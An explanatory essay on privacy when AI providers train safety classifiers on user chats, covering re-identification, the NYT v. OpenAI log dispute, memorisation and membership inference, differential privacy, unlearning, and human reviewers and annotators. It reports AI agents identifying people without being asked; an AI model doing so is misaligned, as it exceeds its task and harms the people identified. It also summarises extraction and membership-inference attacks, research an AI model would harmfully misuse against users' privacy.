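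In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents. In the version with the least information, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a conventional matching method. Such attacks assume that the attacker already has other records about the same people, such as public film reviews under their real names. In other tests, the agents sometimes linked people to their identities without being asked. A developer who gives an agent masked conversations and a web browser for an innocent purpose could therefore identify users by accident.

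A stranger probably couldn't find Nora by searching the web, because the facts in her message aren't public. The greater danger is someone who already knows the family. A neighbour, a colleague or a contractor who reads filtered chats and lives nearby could recognise her without software. None of these studies measures that risk, and better masking of names and addresses would do little to reduce it.

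The provider may also be able to undo the masking. While it still holds the original conversation, anyone with access to both versions could search for an unmasked sentence and find Nora's account. Deleting the original promptly prevents this search.

Cheaper attacks also affect whether data counts as legally anonymous, because the test considers the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify people. A method that costs a few dollars is harder to dismiss as unlikely than one that needs an expert for a day.

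Besides masking details, a provider could use a model to make them more general. The model could rewrite the island midwife as a health worker in a rural area, which would keep the meaning that a crisis classifier needs. The provider would still need to test whether an attacking model could identify the writer, because people are bad at guessing which details identify them. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest detecting personal details on the user's own device and warning the user before the message is sent. Privacy Filter is small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser, so a provider could offer this now. Nora might accept a suggestion to replace "Daniel Marsh" with "my brother", and the chatbot's advice would be just as good.

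### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A court in New York had to decide how much protection de-identification gives in practice. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations later joined the case. The publishers wanted ChatGPT logs to see how the chatbot used their work.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) traces the dispute. In July 2025 the news organisations asked the court for a sample of 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million and promised to remove personal details with a custom tool. The news organisations accepted the smaller number but kept the right to ask for more. In October OpenAI offered instead to search the 20 million and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' articles. The news organisations objected the next day,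 and on 7 November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

OpenAI appealed to its users for support in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). It said it had drawn the conversations at random from consumer accounts between December 2022 and November 2024. It said it would remove personal details and passwords, and that only the newspaper's outside lawyers and their technical consultants could read the result. Business customers were exempt, but OpenAI mentioned no exemption for people who had opted out of training.

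OpenAI argued in its formal objection, *Memorandum of Law* (2025), that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's replies copied articles. It said the news organisations conceded this. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations.

Wang rejected the argument and refused to reconsider on 2 December, finding that OpenAI still hadn't shown how the order put users' privacy at risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders. He accepted that conversations without copied text could still matter, because they might support OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

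Stein relied on three protections together: cutting the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, de-identifying them, and issuing a protective order that restricted what the lawyers could do with them. This approach is sensible because masking doesn't have to be perfect if few people can read the text and a court can punish them for misusing it. Still, if each conversation contained two identifiers and the tool caught 98% of them, about 790,000 of the 20 million conversations would have at least one left. The real figure could be quite different, because many conversations contain no identifiers and OpenAI used a different tool.

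OpenAI had also cited an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls. Stein considered the privacy interests in that case much stronger, because ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily. But a person who chooses to ask a chatbot for help hasn't agreed to share the conversation with a newspaper's lawyers.

OpenAI handed over the sample after the January ruling required it to. In The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), filed on 9 July, the news organisations accused OpenAI of redacting so much that the conversations were "unusable". According to Darth Sahara's *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (2026), a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, they put the number of automatic redactions at about 19 billion, which would average 950 per conversation. No ordinary conversation contains 950 personal details,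 so either most of what the tool redacted wasn't personal or the count includes every redacted word or character.

The news organisations also alleged that OpenAI had two de-identified samples, of about 10 million and 78 million conversations, before the lawsuit began. Darth Sahara reports their claim that OpenAI had searched these samples while developing a system to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted text. If so, the company was using de-identified conversations from ordinary users to build a copyright filter rather than a safety filter. The samples total about 88 million conversations, and Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million further logs in March 2026. These are probably the same conversations.

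OpenAI called the accusations "blatantly false" and said the Times was trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected to the case, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The copyright case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November, Rijo reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). By then the news organisations' side had held the 20 million conversations for at least four months.

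## What a trained model keeps from the conversations

Even if masking removes Daniel's name, a model still trains on the rest of Nora's message and can sometimes repeat parts of it word for word, which researchers call memorisation. An attacker can also use membership inference, working out from a model's output whether a particular text was in its training data. A chatbot can reproduce memorised text directly because it writes sentences. A safety classifier returns only a score, but that can be enough for membership inference.

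### What chatbots repeat

Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference, a way to test whether a particular record was in a model's training data, in 2017. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with the language model GPT-2 and used membership inference to pick out passages it had probably memorised. Milad Nasr and colleagues later extracted gigabytes of training text from various models, and bypassed the training that normally stops ChatGPT from reproducing it.

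Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, reviewed this work and ran their own test. They gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, the openings of 1,000 passages that each appeared only once in its training data. With the best method, the top-ranked continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly 50.7% of the time, so a model can reproduce text that appeared only once. The rate for ordinary text would be much lower, because the passages came from a public competition whose organisers had chosen relatively easy ones.

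Commercial chatbots can reproduce memorised text too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting near-verbatim passages from several of them and, in a few cases, whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the researchers mostly chose books that another model had memorised heavily, and well-known books tend to appear online many times, while a private message normally appears once.

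The most recent measurements cover fine-tuning, the stage where private text is most likely to enter a model. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four small models, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text leading up to a detail and checked whether the model produced the detail. Llama 3.2 produced 16% of the details that appeared five times, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared twenty times. Gemma 3 produced almost none of those that appeared ten times, but 62% of those that appeared fifty times. In a separate test of 50 details, Gemma 2 produced none after one appearance and 98% after fifty.

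This test favoured the attacker, because the models were being trained to output personal details. In refusal training, Nora's message is only the input, and the model learns to produce the reply. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using 26,306 German hospital discharge reports. They trained models to write follow-up plans from reports that contained patients' names, then tried to extract the names.

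When Szep and colleagues gave a small Llama model the 50 tokens before a name, it completed the correct name only once, the same as before fine-tuning. When they also supplied the name's first letter, it succeeded 91 times, up from 25 before fine-tuning, though both totals covered just 15 different names. The model had retained some information about names it never needed to write, but an attacker would have gained little. The researchers regard their attack as roughly a lower bound, and cleverer prompts might extract more.

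They also found that repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in how often a name came out, which seems to contradict Noor and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that repetition matters most when the model is trained to produce the repeated detail. A chatbot is unlikely to reproduce a message that appeared only once in its training data, as an input. The risk is greater if Nora confides in the chatbot every evening and the provider trains on all her conversations.

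### What a classifier's score can reveal

Suppose that Nora's message is ambiguous, and that a classifier that has never seen it gives a 60% probability that it indicates self-harm. A classifier that trained on the message, with the label "self-harm", might give 90%. An attacker who can query both classifiers can compare the probabilities that they assign to the correct label:

signal = log(target's probability) − log(reference's probability)

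Here the signal is log(0.9 / 0.6) ≈ 0.41. For an obvious message, the two classifiers might give 99% and 98%, and the signal would be only about 0.01. Ambiguous messages therefore reveal more about membership than obvious ones.

*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack built on this principle. The attack uses a third classifier to find the conversations that are hardest to label, and targets only those. Against a classifier that detects users in distress, it identified 19% of the distress conversations in the training data while wrongly picking 5% of conversations outside it. That was 3.5 times as many as the best existing attack found. The 19% probably applies to the hard cases rather than to the whole training set.

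How much an attacker learns depends on what share of the candidate conversations were in the training data. If half of 2,000 conversations were, the attack would flag 190 correctly and 50 wrongly. If only 10 of 1,000 were, it would flag about 2 correctly and 50 wrongly, so almost all the flagged conversations would not have been in the training data.

The attacker must also have the conversation already. Someone who stole Nora's message would learn only that the provider trained on it, while someone who found it in a leaked file could gain some evidence that it was genuine. Nora could in principle run the same test to check whether the provider respected her opt-out, but the test makes too many errors to prove anything about one message.

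Harmful conversations may be at greater risk because they are rare, and developers sometimes copy rare examples so that a classifier sees them more often. Hughes and colleagues found that using two or four copies of each example raised the attack's success by 0.11 and 0.14, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one case it reached 0.955. Having a model paraphrase the examples instead lowered the attack's success by 0.08 and 0.10, and the classifier still became more accurate. A provider with few crisis messages therefore has good reason to paraphrase them rather than copy them.

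Screening out vulnerable messages beforehand probably won't work, since Hughes and colleagues found nothing distinctive about their content. Adding a little random noise to the classifier's output reduced the attack's success by two to five percentage points and the classifier's accuracy by less than one point.

These experiments used models with up to 12 billion parameters, at most 5,000 training examples, and public datasets rather than real crisis chats. A production classifier trained on far more data may memorise less. The attacker in the experiments saw exact probabilities, whereas a chatbot user normally sees only whether the system blocked a message or showed a banner. A provider that publishes its classifier loses that protection, because anyone can then see the probabilities.

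A classifier can even reveal text from its training data. For *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* (2022), researchers trained a classifier to sort Reddit posts by forum, after planting a phrase 100 times in the rarest category of the training data. They recovered part of the phrase by searching for words that fitted the classifier's output. Few real messages appear 100 times, so this is a much smaller danger than a chatbot reciting its training data.

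### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a trained system outputs. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, give the standard definition:

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

M is the training procedure, which includes random choices. D is the dataset with Nora's message, and D′ is the same dataset without it. S is any set of possible results, and the formula must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Adding or removing her message can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Developers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records.

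The formula limits membership inference. Let S be the set of models that lead an attacker to conclude that Nora's message was in the training data. Suppose the attacker concludes this 5% of the time when the message wasn't there. Ignoring δ, the attacker can be right at most e^ε × 5% of the time when it was there, which is about 14% for ε = 1 and 37% for ε = 2. For ε = 5, e^ε is about 148, so the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. Swapping D and D′ gives a tighter limit, but it still allows the attacker to detect the message 99% of the time when it was there.

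Ponomareva and colleagues describe ε values below ten as reasonable in practice and values below one as strong. At an ε near ten, the guarantee alone gives an individual very little protection, but real attacks usually fall far short of the worst case. When Noor and colleagues trained their four models with ε = 5, they extracted none of the planted details in 9,600 attempts.

### How private training works

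Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, calculates how to change the parameters to reduce the model's errors, and makes a small change in that direction. The standard private method, DP-SGD, modifies this process:

1. The software calculates a separate change, called a gradient, for each example in a random batch.
2. It clips each gradient g to a maximum length C, by dividing g by max(1, ‖g‖ / C). If C is 1 and Nora's unusual message produces a gradient of length 4, the software shrinks it to a quarter of its size.
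3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size.
4. It updates the model and records how much privacy the step has used.

Clipping limits how much Nora's message can change the model, and the noise hides whether the message changed it at all. Clipping alone isn't reliable. In the experiments by Noor and colleagues, it reduced extraction from Llama 3.2 at ten repetitions from 64% to almost nothing, but at fifty repetitions the model still output every detail. With Gemma 3 at fifty repetitions, clipping increased extraction from 62% to 83%.

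The record in the last step matters because every use of the data reveals a little more. The simplest method adds up the values of ε, so 100 steps at 0.01 each give a total of 1. Specialised software calculates a lower, more accurate total, partly because each step uses only a random sample of the data. Training has to stop once the total reaches the chosen budget.

The guarantee covers a "privacy unit", which may be one message or everything from one user. If ε is 0.5 for each message and Nora contributes 20 messages, the simplest bound for all 20 is 20 × 0.5 = 10. Her messages could then make some results about 22,000 times more likely, compared with 1.65 times for one message. The people who write the most would have the weakest protection, as Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. A provider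 can avoid this by capping the number of messages from each user and clipping each user's combined contribution.

Protecting users also helps Daniel. If only Nora mentions him, protecting everything she wrote protects what she wrote about him. If their mother also tells the chatbot about him, the guarantee for Daniel is roughly half as strong. Masking offers no comparable guarantee, because it fails completely whenever it misses his name.

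### The cost in accuracy

Google used differential privacy throughout the initial training of VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long conversation could fill several sequences, so the guarantee doesn't cover all of a user's data together. Google tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every earlier Gemma model in the comparison.

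The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and of the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Completing everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Private training doesn't explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also used an older architecture and training recipe. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers only its original training data. After Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, it supplied 46% of the details that appeared fifty times.

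A provider could instead apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning on conversations, but this can also make the model less accurate. Noor and colleagues tested whether models could tell if one sentence followed from another. Private fine-tuning lowered Gemma 2's accuracy from 87% to 74% and Llama 3.2's from 79% to 47%. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%. These losses may be larger than necessary, since the team used the same small batches for private and ordinary training, and private training usually needs much larger ones to dilute the noise.

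Accuracy is likely to fall most for rare categories. Clipping stops a few unusual examples from having a strong effect, and the noise is no smaller for a small category. In *Activity Recognition on Avatar-Anonymized Datasets with Masked Differential Privacy* (2024), which used videos of people at home, the private model at ε = 5 still recognised common activities such as eating and walking but never recognised some rare ones, including taking pills. *Steps Adaptive Decay DPSGD* (2025) reviews similar findings for minority groups in image and text classification. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (2024) concludes that private neural networks may be unsuitable when a category has few examples, and reports better results from simpler models.

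None of these studies measured the detection of self-harm in chats. But their results suggest that a privately trained crisis classifier might miss messages about self-harm, so a provider should test it on those messages separately rather than rely on overall accuracy.

### Synthetic conversations with a privacy guarantee

A provider can also replace the real conversations with synthetic ones. It takes a language model trained on public text, fine-tunes it on the real conversations with differential privacy, and uses it to generate new ones. Any later use of the generated text keeps the same privacy guarantee, as long as nobody goes back to the originals. Developers can then read, label and correct the synthetic conversations, and train an ordinary classifier on them.

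*Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* (Kurakin and Ponomareva, 2024) describes a Google safety classifier that checks the output of a language model on mobile phones. Google generated a differentially private synthetic version of its unsafe content and trained the classifier on that. The article doesn't give the classifier's accuracy or its ε, but it shows that the method is practical enough for a product.

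In Kurakin and Ponomareva's experiments on film reviews, business reviews and news articles, a classifier trained on private synthetic text was often more accurate than one trained privately on the originals. The generator's earlier training on a huge amount of public text probably helped. The best results came from adjusting about 20 million of the generator's 8 billion parameters, because private training adds more noise when more parameters are adjusted. Google Research later found the same advantage over direct private training when classifying reviews of academic papers.

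The method can also supply requests for training chatbots. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) trained a generator on users' instructions with differential privacy, then selected from its output so that the mix of requests resembled the real one. Generators trained without differential privacy leaked some of their training samples, so synthetic text isn't necessarily private.

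The quality of private synthetic text is improving. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) reports a 20% gain over earlier work on a measure of how closely such text resembles the original. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, showed private text to an existing model instead of training on it, and applied differential privacy to the model's choice of each next token. Earlier versions of this approach produced fewer than ten examples at reasonable privacy levels, while theirs produced thousands.

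Private fine-tuning of a generator still needs a lot of data, with a minimum in the tens of thousands of privacy units according to Ponomareva and colleagues. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, so finding 10,000 such messages from different users would mean searching at least 20 million messages. A large provider could do that, but a small one probably couldn't.

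Even with differential privacy, a generator can produce a story that happens to resemble a rare one such as Nora's. Differential privacy ensures only that the story would have been nearly as likely without her message. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that users may still object, and presents a method that generates text only from themes that enough people share. This would protect the island midwife, but it could leave out a new kind of harm that only a few users have described. A provider could use such a method for common crises and have specialists write examples of the rare ones.

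Synthetic text reduces what later systems and readers can learn about Nora, but it doesn't replace her permission, because the provider still has to collect the original conversations and train the generator on them.

### Deleting a conversation from a trained model

Anthropic acknowledges that opting out or deleting a chat does not change a finished model. A separate legal question is whether a model that holds traces of a message is itself personal data.

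The surest way to remove Nora's message is to train the model again without it. US regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy whole models, but retraining a large chatbot for one person would be extremely expensive. Retraining a classifier is much cheaper. Hughes and colleagues took between eight minutes and ten hours to train each of theirs on a single processor. A production classifier would take longer, but providers already retrain classifiers when their policies change. They could leave deleted conversations out of the next version and retire the old one by a fixed date.

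To do that, the provider has to find Nora's message in the training set even after separating it from her account. It could give the training copy a random code and store the same code with her chat, so that deleting one deletes the other. The code would also let the provider trace the copy back to her, so the provider would need to restrict access to the link between the copy and her chat.

Unlearning is meant to remove an example's effect without full retraining. Developers typically adjust the model until it stops producing the unwanted text, then test it with questions about that text. Passing shows only that the model doesn't reveal the text in response to those prompts, not that it is the same as a model that never trained on the text.

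Compressing a model can restore content it had unlearned. Companies often round a model's parameters to 4-bit numbers to make it cheaper to run. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods and found that this rounding brought back forgotten content, even in models that had passed an audit beforehand. Rounding to 8 bits did not. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge could return, and attributes this to how little unlearning changes the parameters. In a model with 8 billion parameters, unlearning may change each one by about 0.000001, while 4-bit values are about 0.00084 apart, so rounding erases most of the changes.

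Newer methods do better. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a model that had unlearned a set of books showed no increase in memorisation after 4-bit rounding. For news articles, the score for remembering their contents rose by about 9 points to 29, so some of the knowledge returned. A provider that relies on unlearning should at least test the compressed model it deploys.

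Other tests for leftover traces are also unreliable. Noor and colleagues found that membership inference scores poorly predicted which planted details a model would reveal, and one widely used score was barely better than chance. A low score for Nora's message therefore wouldn't prove that nobody could extract it.

Differential privacy makes deletion less urgent because it limits how far the model can differ from one trained without Nora's message. If the guarantee covers everything she wrote and ε is small, there is little to unlearn. But the provider has to choose this before training, because it can't add the guarantee to a finished model.

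## The people who read and label conversations

Masking and private training don't protect Nora's message during labeling. Before a developer can train a classifier on the message, someone or something has to decide what it means, and often a person reads it. Nora can then lose control over who knows about her self-harm and her brother's alcoholism, and reading the message can distress the annotator.

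The best-documented cases mostly show either a loss of privacy for users or harm to the workers who read the text. Contractors for OpenAI and Meta read users' private conversations to improve the chatbots' replies. In Kenya, workers at the outsourcing company Sama read violent and sexual text, much of it apparently taken from the internet, to help OpenAI build a filter. Labeling real crisis conversations for a classifier could both expose the user and harm the worker.

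### Project Lily

In Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. Cox's September 2026 report on the project drew on leaked instruction guides, internal messages, prompts and the rating system. A reviewer picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's text and summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several of ChatGPT's replies.

Miranda (2026) reports in *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* that each task has four replies. The reviewer marks at least three passages in each reply, explains why they work or don't, and scores the reply from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly possible to improve). With at least twelve passages to mark per task, a conscientious reviewer has to study the conversation.

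The guides ask for replies that are helpful, accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". Reviewers mark down flattery, condescension and excessive emojis. They also mark down replies in which ChatGPT pretends to be human, for example by offering an opinion "as a chef", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). One reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the rules kept changing and often contradicted each other. The work paid more than $50 an hour.

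OpenAI hides usernames from reviewers and says it first runs the text through a version of Privacy Filter. But a "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the prompt, describing what the person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they live. This undoes some of the protection of separating a user's conversations. A reviewer who opened a harmless question from Nora about sleep might learn from the summary that she had been asking about self-harm and her brother. Privacy Filter doesn't screen for that kind of information, so OpenAI would protect users better by leaving the summary out unless the task depends on it.

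The guides tell reviewers to escalate any task that contains personal information or raises a safety concern. Escalation may keep the conversation out of training, but the reviewer has already read it, and whoever handles the escalation will presumably read it too.

### What OpenAI had told users

Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT not to share the conversation. Someone who works with the prompts told him that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing what they wrote. Miranda writes that OpenAI had never explicitly told users about human readers.

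That is too strong, because OpenAI's help page on consumer data lists model improvement among the reasons for human access, and the clause appears to predate Cox's report. But a user could easily miss it. A worried user would probably look first at OpenAI's separate page on how it uses conversations to improve its models, and neither the March 2026 version of that page nor the later help-centre version mentions human readers.

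Cox's publication asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that OpenAI didn't answer at first but pointed to a help page after the story appeared. Google puts a line in Gemini saying that humans review some saved chats. OpenAI could put a similar line beside the box where users type, where far more people would see it than on a help page.

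OpenAI's help page also says that the company logs all access to users' content and requires privacy training before anyone sees it. Logging could help catch a reviewer who went looking for a particular person, but not one who recognised a neighbour by chance. The page asks users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed, but Nora can't follow that advice and still get help with self-harm.

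Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Constantin says this review applies to users who turn on the relevant setting, and happens after Anthropic has removed account identifiers. However, Anthropic had turned the setting on by default for existing users.

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action on 16 September, two days after Cox's report. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* summarises their claim that OpenAI misled people about privacy while outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without consent. The help page will probably be important to OpenAI's defence, but its existence doesn't show that many users knew what it said.

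### Meta's contractors

Contractors for Meta had described similar work a year earlier. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) summarizes Business Insider's interviews with four people Meta had hired through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier. They had seen users' real names, phone numbers, email addresses, selfies and explicit photos. Some users talked to the chatbot as they would to a friend or romantic partner. The contractors said they saw unredacted personal data more often on Meta's projects than on similar work for other technology companies.

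One worker in the Business Insider report estimated that 60% to 70% of the chats they reviewed each week contained identifying details. This is one person's impression of one stream of work. It is close to the share of WildChat queries in which Mireshghallah and colleagues detected an identifier, but that share overstated how many people could be identified. If the worker also counted every name, the share of chats that identified the user would be lower than the estimate. Even if it were only a third of the estimate, someone reading thousands of chats would still see many that identified the user.

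Meta replied that it deliberately limits what personal information contractors see and tells them how to handle it. It added that contractors working on projects to personalise its AI may see certain personal information, in line with its published policies. So Meta doesn't really dispute the workers' main point, at least for those projects.

Users have been learning about this work from journalists since at least 2019. That year, as Smith recounts, the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard extremely sensitive Siri recordings. Other reports described people listening to recordings from Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Xbox, including recordings of children whose consoles had switched on by accident. Facebook was paying contractors to transcribe users' audio chats. The company said those users had opted in, and it paused the practice.

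### Reading for quality and reading for safety

Project Lily's reviewers judge ChatGPT's replies, while safety annotators judge the user's messages, deciding for example whether a message shows signs of self-harm. Cox and Tech Times UK describe Project Lily as separate from OpenAI's safety reviews, in which staff examine conversations that may involve a threat to someone.

The difference matters for privacy because quality reviewers can learn from almost any conversation. Suppose that OpenAI selected a million messages for Project Lily, of which 500 (0.05%) showed signs of suicidal thoughts. A classifier that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest could remove 450 of the 500, along with about 10,000 harmless messages. Losing those would barely affect quality work, since the remaining 990,000 or so are just as useful. Developers of a crisis classifier can't filter out the sensitive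 messages because those are the ones they need.

The two kinds of work overlap. Making ChatGPT less flattering is partly a safety measure, since several lawsuits allege that an especially flattering model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides. A reviewer might need to see some distressed conversations to judge whether a reply comforts someone or simply agrees with them. OpenAI could give that job to a smaller, specially trained team instead of showing crisis messages to hundreds of general reviewers.

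### Text labelling at Sama

The fullest account of safety labelling for OpenAI comes from Billy Perrigo's investigation for TIME, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023). In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. It sent the company tens of thousands of passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. About three dozen workers in Nairobi, split into one team per subject, read and labelled them. OpenAI confirmed that the work helped it remove toxic text from training data and contributed to a tool for detecting such content, which it later built into ChatGPT.

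Workers told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. The passages ranged from about 100 words to more than 1,000. At 250 passages, workers would have had just over two minutes for each if they took no breaks. Sama said the target was 70, which would allow nearly eight minutes each.

Perrigo calculated from contracts and payslips that workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, but Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 after tax. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, which Sama said also had to cover buildings, benefits, managers and quality checks.

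All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. They were entitled to see counsellors, but said sessions were rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to meet targets. One said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could decline any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited. It also said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. If the workers' account is right, OpenAI relied on protections it hadn't checked.

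In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting violent and sexual images, some of which were illegal under US law. OpenAI said it had never asked for the illegal category and blamed a miscommunication. Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Some workers lost their jobs, and others moved to projects that didn't pay the monthly bonus of about $70 they had received for handling explicit material.

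| | Project Lily, 2026 | Sama's text labelling, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Real ChatGPT conversations, filtered for personal details | Passages on abuse, violence and hate, many apparently from the internet |
| Task | Rate ChatGPT's replies | Label the passage itself |
| Purpose | Clearer and less flattering replies | A filter for toxic text |
| Reported pay | More than $50 an hour | $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax, or up to $3.74 according to Sama |
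| Person most at risk | The user | The reader |

The people with the more harmful job earned far less, partly because of where they lived and what skills OpenAI wanted.

### The court cases in Kenya

The main lawsuits about Sama concern its work for a different client, Meta. Sama employed people in Nairobi to moderate Facebook, and more than 180 of them sued Meta and its contractors in 2023 over their dismissal and working conditions. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan courts could hear claims against Meta, which had argued that it wasn't based in Kenya.

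More claims followed, including a suit against Meta and Sama for an average of 120 million Kenyan shillings per person, which Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One worker accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who didn't comply. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* describes more than 100 former workers who are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative. Some people may be involved in more than one of these efforts.

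The dispute was still active in November 2026. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, treats responsibility as an open question when the people protecting a global platform say the work has damaged their mental health. OpenAI's arrangement with Sama raises the same question, but a judgment on Facebook moderation wouldn't directly decide what OpenAI owes anyone. Former workers on the OpenAI project instead petitioned Kenya's parliament in 2023 to investigate their working conditions.

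### What the work does to people

Doctors and researchers have mostly studied people who moderate images and videos. The most alarming figures come from the Facebook litigation. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 former moderators. He diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all of them and rated it severe or extremely severe in 81%, the Guardian reported in December 2024. The diagnoses are strong evidence that many of these people became seriously ill, but they don't show how common this is among moderators generally. Those who had suffered most were probably more likely to sue, and there was no comparison group.

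For *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, Ruth Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed just over 200 moderators using standard questionnaires on psychological distress, general well-being and secondary trauma (symptoms that come from witnessing other people's suffering). Moderators who saw distressing material more often reported more distress and more secondary trauma, though not lower well-being. The link was weaker for people who had supportive colleagues or heard that their work mattered. This pattern is what one would expect if the material caused the symptoms, though a single survey can't establish that it did.

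Anthony Feinstein and colleagues found something similar in *Witnessing images of extreme violence* (2014), a study of 116 journalists who handled violent footage sent in by the public. Those who viewed it more often had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and depression. How long they spent viewing it mattered less.

There is much less research on text. The direct evidence is largely interviews with former Sama workers, who described intrusive visions and damaged relationships. These accounts are credible but too few to show how common such effects are. Text might be easier to bear because annotators don't see an injury or a face, or harder because they have to follow a long account closely to label it. Conversations like Nora's may also affect annotators differently from graphic stories. Nothing in her message is gruesome, but the annotator knows that she is real and can't find out whether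 she is safe.

### Making the work less harmful

The survey by Spence and colleagues supports limiting exposure. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 90 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones, so someone who read 200 of them in a day would see about 17 harmful ones. If developers cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, about 95 of the 200 would be harmful. Innocent users would benefit because strangers would read far fewer of their conversations, but the annotator would be much worse off. A limit on hours or total messages would not prevent this increase, so developers should limit the number of harmful messages each annotator reads.

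Developers often have several people label the same message because annotators disagree. If three people read each of the 1,089 flagged conversations, they would read harmless users' conversations 2,997 times and harmful ones 270 times. It would be better to use one reader and call in others only when the first is unsure.

Counselling probably helps some people, but the dispute at Sama shows that a contract is poor evidence that workers receive it. Workers need paid time for sessions, and that time shouldn't count against their targets. The provider that commissions the work can check whether workers are getting this by asking for attendance figures and speaking to them without their managers present.

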